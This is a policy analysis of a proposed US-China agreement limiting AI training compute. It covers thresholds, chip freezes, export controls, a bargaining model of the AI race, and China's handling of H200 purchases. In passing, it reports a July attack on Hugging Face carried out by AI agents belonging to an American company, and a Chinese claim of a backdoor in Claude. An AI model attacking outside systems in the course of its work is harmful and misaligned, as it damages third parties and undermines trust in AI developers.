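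The ban would affect both countries' leading developers. In the earlier example, the smaller side would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 3 days and the larger in about 7 hours. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that amount, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. The threshold is this low partly to allow for better algorithms. The proposal would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise ordinary consumer computers might eventually be able to train dangerous models.

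The United States would lose more, measured by the models each country could train. In the example, the largest 90-day run would shrink by a factor of about 310 for the larger side and 31 for the smaller, leaving both at the same level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they believe racing to build superintelligence could lead to human extinction, a premise neither government has endorsed.

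China would also gain formal equality with the United States. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the two countries, would decide by consensus, and each country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. The head of that body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Every training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so each government could block such runs in the other's country.

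The draft would do much less to equalise the number of chips. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility, but they could still use it to run existing models, so American companies would keep their much larger capacity to serve customers. The Council could also limit the world's annual production of AI chips to what is needed for replacements and modest growth. The article on production does not specify how the two countries would divide those chips. If each received its current share, the production limit would work much like a freeze.

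The United States would have to drop some of its current chip controls. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, whereas the American rules of 2022 presumed denial for China. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to obtain, because each sale would need the Council's consensus. This rule is meant to guard against a country joining, using foreign machines to build up its chip industry, and then leaving. China would have reason to see the rule as aimed at it, since the United States and its allies already have the most advanced chip industry. The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways to make them, which could stop Chinese firms from closing the gap. But sales within a country would need consensus too, so China could block new machines for an American chip factory.

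The agreement would rely on export controls against states that stayed out. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might also ban them from renting chips. Members could then impose sanctions, and might disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed. The paper cites the American controls on AI chips as an especially relevant precedent. As a member, China would be helping to run a system much like the one it denounces. One important difference is that an excluded country could get chips by joining and accepting the same rules, while China today has no set of conditions it could meet to end the American controls.

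The paper argues that the two countries must act against outsiders because a pause by a few developers would not last. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The first estimate suggests that, as of 2025, a large advantage in compute had produced only a small lead in time. The United States might therefore give up less by stopping than its number of chips suggests, though its lead could grow if China's chip shortage worsened.

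### Which limits China could fairly call containment

A limit would contain China if it stopped China from reaching a level of compute that the United States was allowed to keep. Either a freeze or an equal percentage cut to both countries' stocks would do this. Governments have sometimes agreed to unequal limits, as the naval powers did in 1922, but China could fairly object that such a limit would turn its current shortage of chips into a legal obligation.

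A freeze might nevertheless leave China better off than no agreement. China's share of the world's compute has been falling, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Suppose that, without a freeze, the larger side in the example tripled its stock each year and the smaller side doubled its own. After two years they would have 900,000 and 40,000 chips, and the ratio would have grown from 10 to 1 to more than 22 to 1. A freeze at the start would have stopped the larger side from adding 800,000 chips and the smaller side from adding 30,000. But if Chinese planners expect their chip industry to catch up, they would see the same freeze as a permanent loss.

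The date of a freeze would also matter. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site had about 41,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and 81,000 by mid-August, after another building opened. A freeze signed in June would have left the site at about half its present size. Each government would want to sign just after its own large data centres opened and before the other's did.

China could not reasonably call an equal ceiling containment, because it could build up to the same level as the United States. China would have a stronger complaint if Washington set the ceiling well above China's stock and kept refusing to sell it chips, because the chip controls would then be holding China back while the ceiling restricted only the United States. The same applies to a limit on training runs if Chinese developers could not reach it without American chips.

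American officials would compare any limit with their present position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that strong export controls and well-protected models might let Washington control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, without an international agreement, at least in the short term. An equal ceiling looks very unattractive by comparison, since American companies would have to give up most of their chips.

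A training-run limit, which falls between a freeze and an equal ceiling, probably has the best chance of suiting both governments. American companies could keep their chips and customers, while Chinese developers would have a fixed level to aim for. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, nearly all the losses would fall on the United States at first. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, both countries would have to give up training models they can already build.

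## Do the controls give China a reason to accept limits or a reason to refuse them?

Whether China would accept a limit on compute depends partly on what it expects to happen without one. If the chip controls leave China likely to lose the AI race, an agreement that limits American developers should appeal to it. Supporters of the controls call this leverage. Critics think the controls slow China too little to frighten it, and that they convince Beijing any limit Washington proposes is another attempt to contain China. Both camps focus on China, but the controls also affect how much Washington would concede.

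### The case for maximum pressure

McGuire makes the fullest case for using the controls as leverage. Writing shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and argued that this was close enough for Beijing to try to catch up instead of accepting real constraints. He recommended a "maximum pressure" campaign that would close every gap in the controls while the two governments talked about safety. He preferred this to loosening the controls and hoping that a stronger China would keep its promises, or to waiting for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders.

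He expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Chinese developers make up part of the shortage by buying the American chips they are allowed to, renting others abroad, smuggling more in, and making their own with American tools. He says the American lead could grow from 8 months to 18 or 24 if Washington stopped all of this.

He thinks that kind of lead would frighten Beijing into negotiating, in return for modest constraints on American AI. China would have little to bargain with, but he thinks it would keep the agreement because superior American models would help Washington catch and punish cheating.

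Under this plan, Washington would offer China limits on US AI rather than access to chips. McGuire wants export controls kept out of the safety talks, and the Carnegie Endowment also rejects "chips for safety" deals. The plan therefore depends on Washington restraining itself when it is furthest ahead, and McGuire does not explain why it would.

McGuire expects the controls to hurt China more each year, as he told his colleague Sebastian Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026). Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and Huawei's own plans imply a 17-fold difference in two years, while leading models need more and more compute. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute to complete a leading training run in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it a lot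 of chips.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States could lead China by 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens the controls and stops distillation. The company, which competes with Chinese developers, also argues that engaging China on safety is most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Scott Bessent seems to agree. According to Domino Theory, he said in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China had the lead. He did not say how much of the American lead he attributed to the controls.

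These forecasts could easily be wrong. McGuire gives no calculation for his 18 or 24 months, and he acknowledges that distillation works against his forecast, because better American models give Chinese developers more to copy. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since narrowed one of the gaps he complained about, which will partly test his prediction.

The best evidence so far that a frightened China will negotiate is its response to Anthropic's Mythos model. After Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The next month, Beijing agreed to an official dialogue. This looks like the response McGuire predicts, but he also writes that the Chinese government had long wanted such a dialogue, so agreeing to one was hardly a concession.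 Mythos also alarmed Washington, even though the US was ahead.

### Why pressure might fail

Mallaby supported the controls in January 2023 but began to doubt them as Chinese models improved. He told The Wire China that they were "an act of aggression" and that it is hard to imagine seeing them differently from the receiving end. On an eight-day visit to China in 2026, he had about 30 conversations about AI, and people raised safety unprompted. But his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party wanted to do little but accelerate, and Mallaby doesn't claim to have surveyed Chinese opinion. He thinks American officials are too sure that China cannot be interested in safety, though he would not give up the controls unilaterally.

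On the podcast, Mallaby argued that in 2022 the Biden administration had to either treat China as the main danger and deny it chips, or recruit China to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. Once it chose to deny the chips, he said, it could not expect China's help. McGuire replied that officials had considered joint management with China and thought it much riskier than a large American lead. They believed the United States could keep such a lead and that China would not cooperate in good faith.

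In 2025 the consultant Paul Triolo went further, writing in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policy had blocked an international safety regime and would continue to do so, because no global rules can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The two governments agreed on the incident channel of September 2026 while the controls were in force, which counts against the strongest reading of his claim. In 2026 he argued, in remarks quoted by Domino Theory, that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and "illicit extraction" makes technical talks on safety harder. This narrower argument fits the record better, particularly the meeting in Geneva.

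Triolo also doubts that a frightened rival will negotiate. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Either country might consider attacking the other's data centres. McGuire's plan assumes that fear of American AI will lead China to negotiate, but nobody has yet seen how a nuclear power behaves when it falls two years behind in AI.

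Other critics say the controls won't produce a lead that large. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites widespread smuggling and more efficient algorithms. It adds that the country that puts AI to use fastest may benefit more than the one with the best model. Mallaby, who thinks China is only about six months behind, also argues this. McGuire agrees when the lead is short, but says that no advantage in deploying AI could make up for being 18 to 24 months behind.

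The controls may also encourage China to do without American chips. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that Beijing would rather have worse chips for a time than depend on the United States permanently. Beijing's behaviour in the spring supports this view. By mid-May, its objections had kept Chinese companies from buying any of the H200s that Washington had approved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

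Chinese companies seem to want the chips more than their government does. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But the government would negotiate any limit on compute, and it turns down H200s, so withholding them gives the US little leverage. Threatening to withhold better chips, or the tools to make them, might have more effect.

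China can apply pressure of its own. In 2025 it retaliated so effectively against American tariffs that Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. It has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension is due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

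In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate, borrows a test from the political scientist William Norris. Economic pressure works if the target needs the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, has no good substitute, and faces a demand small enough to concede. Andrade thinks American tariffs and export controls failed on all three counts. He may be too harsh about advanced chips, for which China still has no equal substitute. But the size of the demand is a problem. He says the controls in effect required Beijing to accept American dominance indefinitely. A freeze on chips would require nearly the same concession, while a limit on training runs set at a level Chinese developers could reach would require a much smaller one.

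Beijing also has reason to suspect that a limit would be another way to deny it compute. Chatham House suggests adding compute thresholds to the export controls, along with restrictions on who may query advanced models and checks on cloud customers, because several barriers would be harder for adversaries to get around than one. The United States and its partners would use these thresholds against China, not as a mutual limit. If an American negotiator proposed a threshold, Chinese officials could reasonably ask which kind was meant. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to the Jewish World Review.

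The critics have not shown that China would accept a compute cap if Washington relaxed the controls. Mallaby mainly wants both governments to review models before release and to restrict open-weight models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Triolo proposes a "crisis management mechanism". The paper itself objects to treating the AI dialogue as an arms control negotiation. China could want all these measures and still refuse to limit its compute.

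### A simple model of the bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that because fighting destroys things rivals could have shared, there is normally a settlement both would prefer, and he asked why they fail to reach it. Robert Powell developed the answer for rivals whose relative power is changing, notably in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Their reasoning also applies to an AI race, which, like a war, is a costly contest that two countries could settle.

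The following illustration uses invented numbers. The winner of the race gets a prize of 100, and racing costs each side 30 in expected harm from accidents, misuse or conflict. For either side:

**value of racing = 100 × chance of winning − 30**

If China's chance is 50 per cent, racing is worth 20 to each country. Any deal that avoids the race and gives China between 20 and 80 of the prize is better for both. If the controls cut China's chance to 20 per cent, racing is worth −10 to China and 50 to the United States, and the range runs from −10 to 50. (At the bottom of that range, China would get none of the prize and would also concede something else, perhaps on trade.)

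The range is 60 wide in both cases because its width is the total harm the two sides avoid by not racing. The controls move the terms in Washington's favour but do not increase a deal's combined value to the two countries.

If a deal gives China 40 and the United States 60, it is better than racing at even odds by 20 for China and 40 for the United States. With the controls, it is better than racing by 50 for China but only 10 for the United States. McGuire is therefore right that pressure gives China a stronger reason to accept a given limit, but it also gives the United States a weaker reason to offer it.

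The controls could also change which limits both countries would accept. Suppose a freeze on chips would be worth 10 to China and an equal ceiling 50. If the two countries were equally likely to win the race, China would refuse the freeze, but both would gain from the equal ceiling. With the controls, China would prefer the freeze to racing, but the United States would gain nothing from the equal ceiling. Both would accept a limit worth 30 to China, perhaps a ceiling on training runs, with or without the controls.

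The controls change the width of the range only if they change the harm from racing. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper testing, so a large lead would make the race safer. If such a lead cut the expected harm to the United States from 30 to 10, Washington would offer China no more than 30, and the range would shrink to 40. Triolo expects the controls to make conflict more likely. If they raised the harm to 45 on each side, the range would widen to 90, provided both governments recognised the danger. A safer race is better in itself, but it gives the two sides less to gain from an agreement to end it.

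### Why the two sides might miss a deal

In the model, there is always a deal that both sides prefer if they agree about the odds. But they may disagree, and the odds may be changing.

| What the governments believe | Least China would accept | Most Washington would give | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put China's chance at 50% | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Both put it at 20% | −10 | 50 | 60 |
| Beijing says 50%, Washington 20% | 20 | 50 | 30 |
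| Beijing says 50%, Washington 20%, and the prize is 200 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Beijing says 50%, Washington 20%, and Washington expects no harm to itself | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Both say 20% today, but Beijing expects 50% later | 40 | 50 | 10 |

In the last row, Beijing expects to win half the prize in a later deal but lose 10 by racing until then, so it will accept no less than 40 now. Washington does not share that forecast and offers at most 50.

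There is fair evidence that China is waiting. It turned down the H200, accepting a chip shortage now in the hope of independence later. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* points out that China also seems to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from behind. This is a discouraging parallel for McGuire, because if inferiority alone made Beijing want limits, it should have wanted nuclear limits by now. But Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies fear falling further behind for lack of compute. If the government came to share that fear, it would have a reason to agree to limits early.

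A large prize makes any disagreement about the odds more damaging, as the table shows. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the controls are hard to justify unless superintelligence is close. It argued in February that progress had levelled off, two months before Anthropic released Mythos to its partners. Trump has since told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). A president who believes this will be reluctant to accept only a share of the prize.

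Even if the terms suited both sides, each might expect the other to cheat. Under the earlier deal that gives the United States 60, a country might get nothing if it keeps the limit while its rival secretly breaks it. In that case, with even odds of winning the race, Washington should sign unless it thinks the chance of Chinese cheating is above two in three. The controls make racing worth more to the United States, so with them it should refuse once that chance exceeds one in six. China should accept up to a one in two chance of American cheating at even odds, and any chance with the controls in place. A stronger American position would thus make Washington more demanding about verification.

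McGuire expects American superiority to keep China honest, but the further China fell behind, the less it could do about an American breach, except perhaps to cut off minerals. This matters because, as Powell's work explains, a promise by the stronger side is worth little if nothing will stop that side from demanding better terms later. Both countries are also giving each other new reasons for suspicion. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao Qian works, describes American plans for security reviews of Chinese models and a Chinese claim to have found a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba stopped using Claude internally. It warns that such exchanges could undermine the dialogue.

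### What a lead does to American willingness

The most direct evidence is for Washington's confidence that it can win. On the podcast, McGuire said the "North Star" of American policy should be the largest possible lead over China. He did not say how big the lead would have to be before the US could trade it for an agreement. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He was talking about AI rules in general, but a compute cap would threaten that leadership far more than an incident channel does.

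American officials are not using the controls to seek a limit on compute either. They told the Los Angeles Times in November that the controls were not negotiable. Bessent had pushed for the remote-access rule for months against resistance inside the administration, which issued it after a suspected Chinese espionage operation had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. GZERO Media thinks the government meant the rule to calm public anger, and expects Congress to add more controls. These events gave Beijing no evidence that accepting limits would bring relief from the controls, or that refusing them had caused the new rule.

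A lead could still make Washington more willing to restrain its own companies. Anthropic argues that governments in a close race avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind, and Amodei proposed in his September essay to use part of the American lead to slow down. According to Domino Theory, McGuire told Politico that a wider lead would let the United States write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. McGuire's approach may be a realistic route to safety standards, but it is a poor route to a mutual limit because China would be adopting rules that Washington had chosen for itself and could presumably change.

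The United States has been ahead throughout the controls and has not publicly proposed a limit on compute. Supporters of maximum pressure can reply that an eight-month lead is too short to test their theory, but they still need to explain why Washington would become more generous as its position improves. The model suggests it would become less generous.

Such a reason could come from dangers that remain even if the United States is ahead. McGuire accepts that preventing terrorists from building biological weapons with AI will eventually require cooperation with China, however far behind it is. This gives Washington a motive to limit the release of Chinese models, but little motive to limit its own compute. The July attack on Hugging Face might give it a stronger one, because the agents responsible belonged to an American company. If officials concluded that larger American training runs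 endangered the United States, they would value racing less and could offer China better terms even if the balance of chips stayed the same.

Washington might also want a limit, particularly a freeze, if it expected its lead to fade. If MacCarthy is right that the controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency, American leverage is shrinking and Washington should bargain soon. If McGuire is right that the controls hurt China more each year, Washington can expect better terms later. Beijing, by contrast, should wait if its chip industry is catching up and settle early if it is not. If Washington believes McGuire and Beijing believes Huawei that China is catching up, both governments will wait.

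## Would China accept limits in exchange for American chips?

China would probably not accept limits on AI compute in exchange for the chips the US has offered so far, because it has rejected most of them even without such a condition. It might consider limits in exchange for better chips, or for the equipment to make its own, but neither government has publicly proposed such a trade. The closest precedent is the trade truce of autumn 2025, in which both governments suspended export controls for commercial reasons.

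### The proposal and its critics

In a "chips for safety" trade, Washington would ease its chip controls and Beijing would make stronger commitments on AI safety. The idea goes back at least to the Geneva talks of May 2024. The magazine article *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the talks, who said the Chinese delegates refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. That would have been a poor bargain for Washington, which would have given up the controls just to start a discussion. This account seems to come from the American side, and Beijing's account of the talks was more positive.

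According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact because they did not stop China from building powerful AI. In an April 2026 essay in The New York Times, he called the AI race a dead heat and argued that Chinese firms had got around the controls by renting data centres abroad, according to the summary *Op-Ed* (2026). Washington has since restricted those rentals. If the new rule works, the controls will hurt China more, so easing them would be a bigger concession.

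Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, oppose trading chips for limits. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote the day before the Beijing summit that the United States should reject any such deal, as it had in 2024. He also thought a grand bargain to end the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He gives little explicit argument against trading chips, but his account of China suggests one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his company's. If China already takes these risks seriously, the United States can discuss them without offering chips in return.

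In July, Sheehan argued that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that does it as a concession to another country will do it half-heartedly. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only looser chip controls.

His argument is strong for safety testing, because a developer can run every required test without trying hard to find problems. It is weaker for a limit on compute, because a government that resents a cap on training runs can still keep to it as long as it expects the other side to notice a breach.

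A different problem with trading chips for compute limits is that China could take delivery and then exceed the limit. Washington could stop further sales but could not get back the chips, which last for years. Beijing would worry that it would hold back its developers and then lose access to the chips anyway. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted by NDTV, expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January. Washington could deliver the chips in instalments, which would reduce the risk to both sides but not remove it.

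The trade could still make sense, because American chips would help China reach the compute limit. Suppose the limit were 10^27 FLOP per training run. On the earlier assumptions, Huawei's data centre at Horinger could do only a quarter of that in 90 days. About 320,000 of Nvidia's H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, could do all of it in the same time. In return, Washington would gain some assurance that Chinese developers would not use the chips to exceed the limit. But China could still use the chips for anything else, including running finished models for its armed forces, and military use was the original reason for the controls.

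### What happened when Washington offered chips

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 export rules. The chip is much slower than the H100 but still valuable for running trained models. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if China did without them, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

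Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The remark angered officials in China, where people still remember the opium trade, and they told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. China's internet regulator, which had also summoned Nvidia over the chip's security, banned the purchase of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later, according to Phenomenal World. Beijing had an obvious reason to refuse the H20, since Lutnick had described selling it as a way to make China dependent.

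In December 2025 Trump offered the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Commerce Department formally changed its policy in January 2026, and began to consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for use at home.
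- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and those that entered the country on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

None of these conditions required China to limit its AI development. Washington relaxed a chip control and asked for money and safeguards in return, so China's response is only indirect evidence of whether it would accept limits in exchange for chips. But if China will not take the chips on commercial terms, it is unlikely to give up more to get them.

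On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few shipments" had taken place under the H200 licences and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By late August the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

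Washington appears to have approved far more chips for export than Beijing has let in. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reported the number of American approvals, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had published. The other figures below come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relies on unnamed sources and an earlier press report.

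| Measure | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved for Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that Beijing might approve in total, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that several large internet companies had each obtained by November 2026 | About 10,000 |

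The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Even at an assumed price of $20,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

Nvidia itself then stopped shipping these chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. Huang had resigned days earlier over the suspected espionage operation but has since returned.

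Three days after Kress spoke, Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" in doing so, AsiaOne reported. Chinese companies did want the H200, and the main obstacle was getting Beijing's permission. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia had told American regulators in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

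### Why Beijing held back

Beijing probably wants above all to build up its own chip industry. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200, which is especially useful for training. These are roughly the rules officials would set if they wanted to give domestic chipmakers customers without crippling the country's best AI developers.

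Washington has strengthened China's case for self-sufficiency by making the supply of American chips unreliable. It blocked the H20 and then allowed it within three months, and a Chinese company that built its business on H200s in 2026 would have lost its supply in November. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December that banning all chip sales would push China to develop its own industry faster. He has a financial interest in saying so, and the H20 and H200 episodes suggest that China keeps developing its own chips even when it is offered American ones.

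Distrust of the chips may also have played a part. The American testing requirement raised fears of tampering, and China's regulator had already questioned the H20's security. But officials probably wouldn't let the country's leading developers train models on the H200 if they believed it contained a backdoor. Distrust also hasn't stopped ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent from ordering more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to Reuters. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. It is unclear whether Beijing will let them all in.

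A third possibility is that Beijing is holding out for better chips. In December 2025 Huang said he did not know whether China would take the H200. "We can't degrade chips that we sell to China; they won't accept that," he said, according to Pakistan Today. A year later he told a Senate committee that China, like every other global power, wants the most sophisticated AI chips (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Prices support this claim, at least for companies. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bars China from buying, cost more than 20 million yuan each on the mainland, over three times as much as H200 servers.

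There is less evidence that the Chinese government is bargaining. It is not known to have offered anything for Blackwell chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the Beijing summit in May, partly because Beijing had become less anxious for relief as it pursued self-sufficiency. If China had been refusing H200s to get Blackwells, it would probably have raised the controls there, though Trump gave contradictory accounts of whether they came up.

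Each explanation implies that China would want something different in exchange for a limit on compute. If Beijing mainly wants self-sufficiency, offering more H200s would achieve almost nothing. If it distrusts the chips, Washington would also have to let Chinese engineers examine them or find some other way to reassure Beijing. If it is holding out for better chips, Blackwells might win a real concession, but the Trump administration has refused to sell them. In Shenzhen, Trump still seemed keen to distinguish the most advanced chips from the lesser ones that American companies could keep selling.

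### The truce of autumn 2025

The two governments have bargained over export controls before, each suspending measures that hurt the other. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's expansion of chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China restricted exports of seven rare-earth elements, and in October it greatly widened those restrictions. The United States had meanwhile adopted its 50% Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to any business they owned at least half of.

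After the Busan summit at the end of October, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China paused its wider rare-earth controls and its minerals ban. Washington has since extended its suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China extended its pause on the wider rare-earth controls to the same date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

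The minerals ban was a harder test. China's waiver of the ban was due to expire on 27 November, eleven days after the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips. Beijing had threatened to retaliate for that restriction, but on 24 November it extended the waiver until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to the same article, so by extending the waiver it held back a powerful means of retaliation.

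China has kept open the option of reinstating its ban on critical mineral exports. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had only extended the ban's suspension. She said its general licensing rules and its ban on supplying the American military remain in force. The day after China announced the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

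The truce is good evidence that Washington will suspend an export control if China offers enough, and that Beijing will make such a deal while the main chip controls stay in place. It is much weaker evidence about AI limits. The Affiliates Rule was only about a month old when Washington suspended it, whereas the chip controls have lasted four years and have strong support in Congress. China gave up trade restrictions of its own but did not have to limit any Chinese industry.

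A trade truce is also easier to enforce than a limit on training runs. American manufacturers would soon notice if gallium stopped arriving, and Washington could restore its own controls in response. If China secretly exceeded the training limit, the United States might not find out until the model was finished. Short extensions also suit tariffs and minerals better than AI limits. The 90-day training run in the earlier examples would outlast the two-month extensions that both governments chose in November, so a limit renewed on that schedule would give neither side much protection.

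### How many chips China can make

McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia. Nvidia accounted for about 70 per cent of American firms' AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so 4 per cent of its output would be under 3 per cent of the American total.

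The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that total had been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would add about 32 million in 2026, nearly all of them American designs. China's chip industry makes about 2% of that in a year, or 640,000, which is slightly more than the reported number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If these figures are even roughly right, Beijing has been holding back about a year's worth of domestic production, so it must either value independence highly or expect a much better offer.

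American restrictions on advanced memory and chipmaking equipment limit what China can produce. They might also speed up its search for substitutes by giving Chinese suppliers a captive market, according to the investment strategist Shay Boloor, cited in Sen's *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. Both could happen at once, with Chinese output growing quickly but still falling further behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects this of Huawei's output if the company cannot get foreign memory chips.

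Access to American chips would become a weaker inducement as China's own output grew. At present, 600,000 H200s would nearly double the computing power that China adds in a year from its own production. If Chinese output quadrupled, the same delivery would add only 23 per cent. This would be true even if American output also quadrupled, keeping China's share at 2 per cent. Washington would then have to offer more chips, or better ones, to get the same concession.

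Making more chips in China could also make a limit easier for Beijing to accept. *MAD problem* reports that Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. If China's chip technology were closer to America's, Chinese leaders could present a compute cap as a deal between equals. They could also reach the permitted level with Chinese chips, which Washington could not withhold later.

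Whether China would accept a cap or a freeze depends on its chip output relative to America's, and current forecasts suggest that the gap will widen. China could therefore lose interest in American chips while it is still too far behind to accept a freeze. Under a limit on training runs, China would need only enough chips to reach the limit. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, that is about half of its estimated production for 2026, though Chinese engineers would still have to get that many domestic chips to work together at close to their rated speed.

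If Beijing mainly wants self-sufficiency, it would probably value chipmaking machines and advanced memory more than finished chips. Washington would find the machines and memory much harder to offer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead, and that once China had used the machines to build a competitive industry, the United States could not reverse that.

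## Could each side verify a limit on hardware it does not trust?

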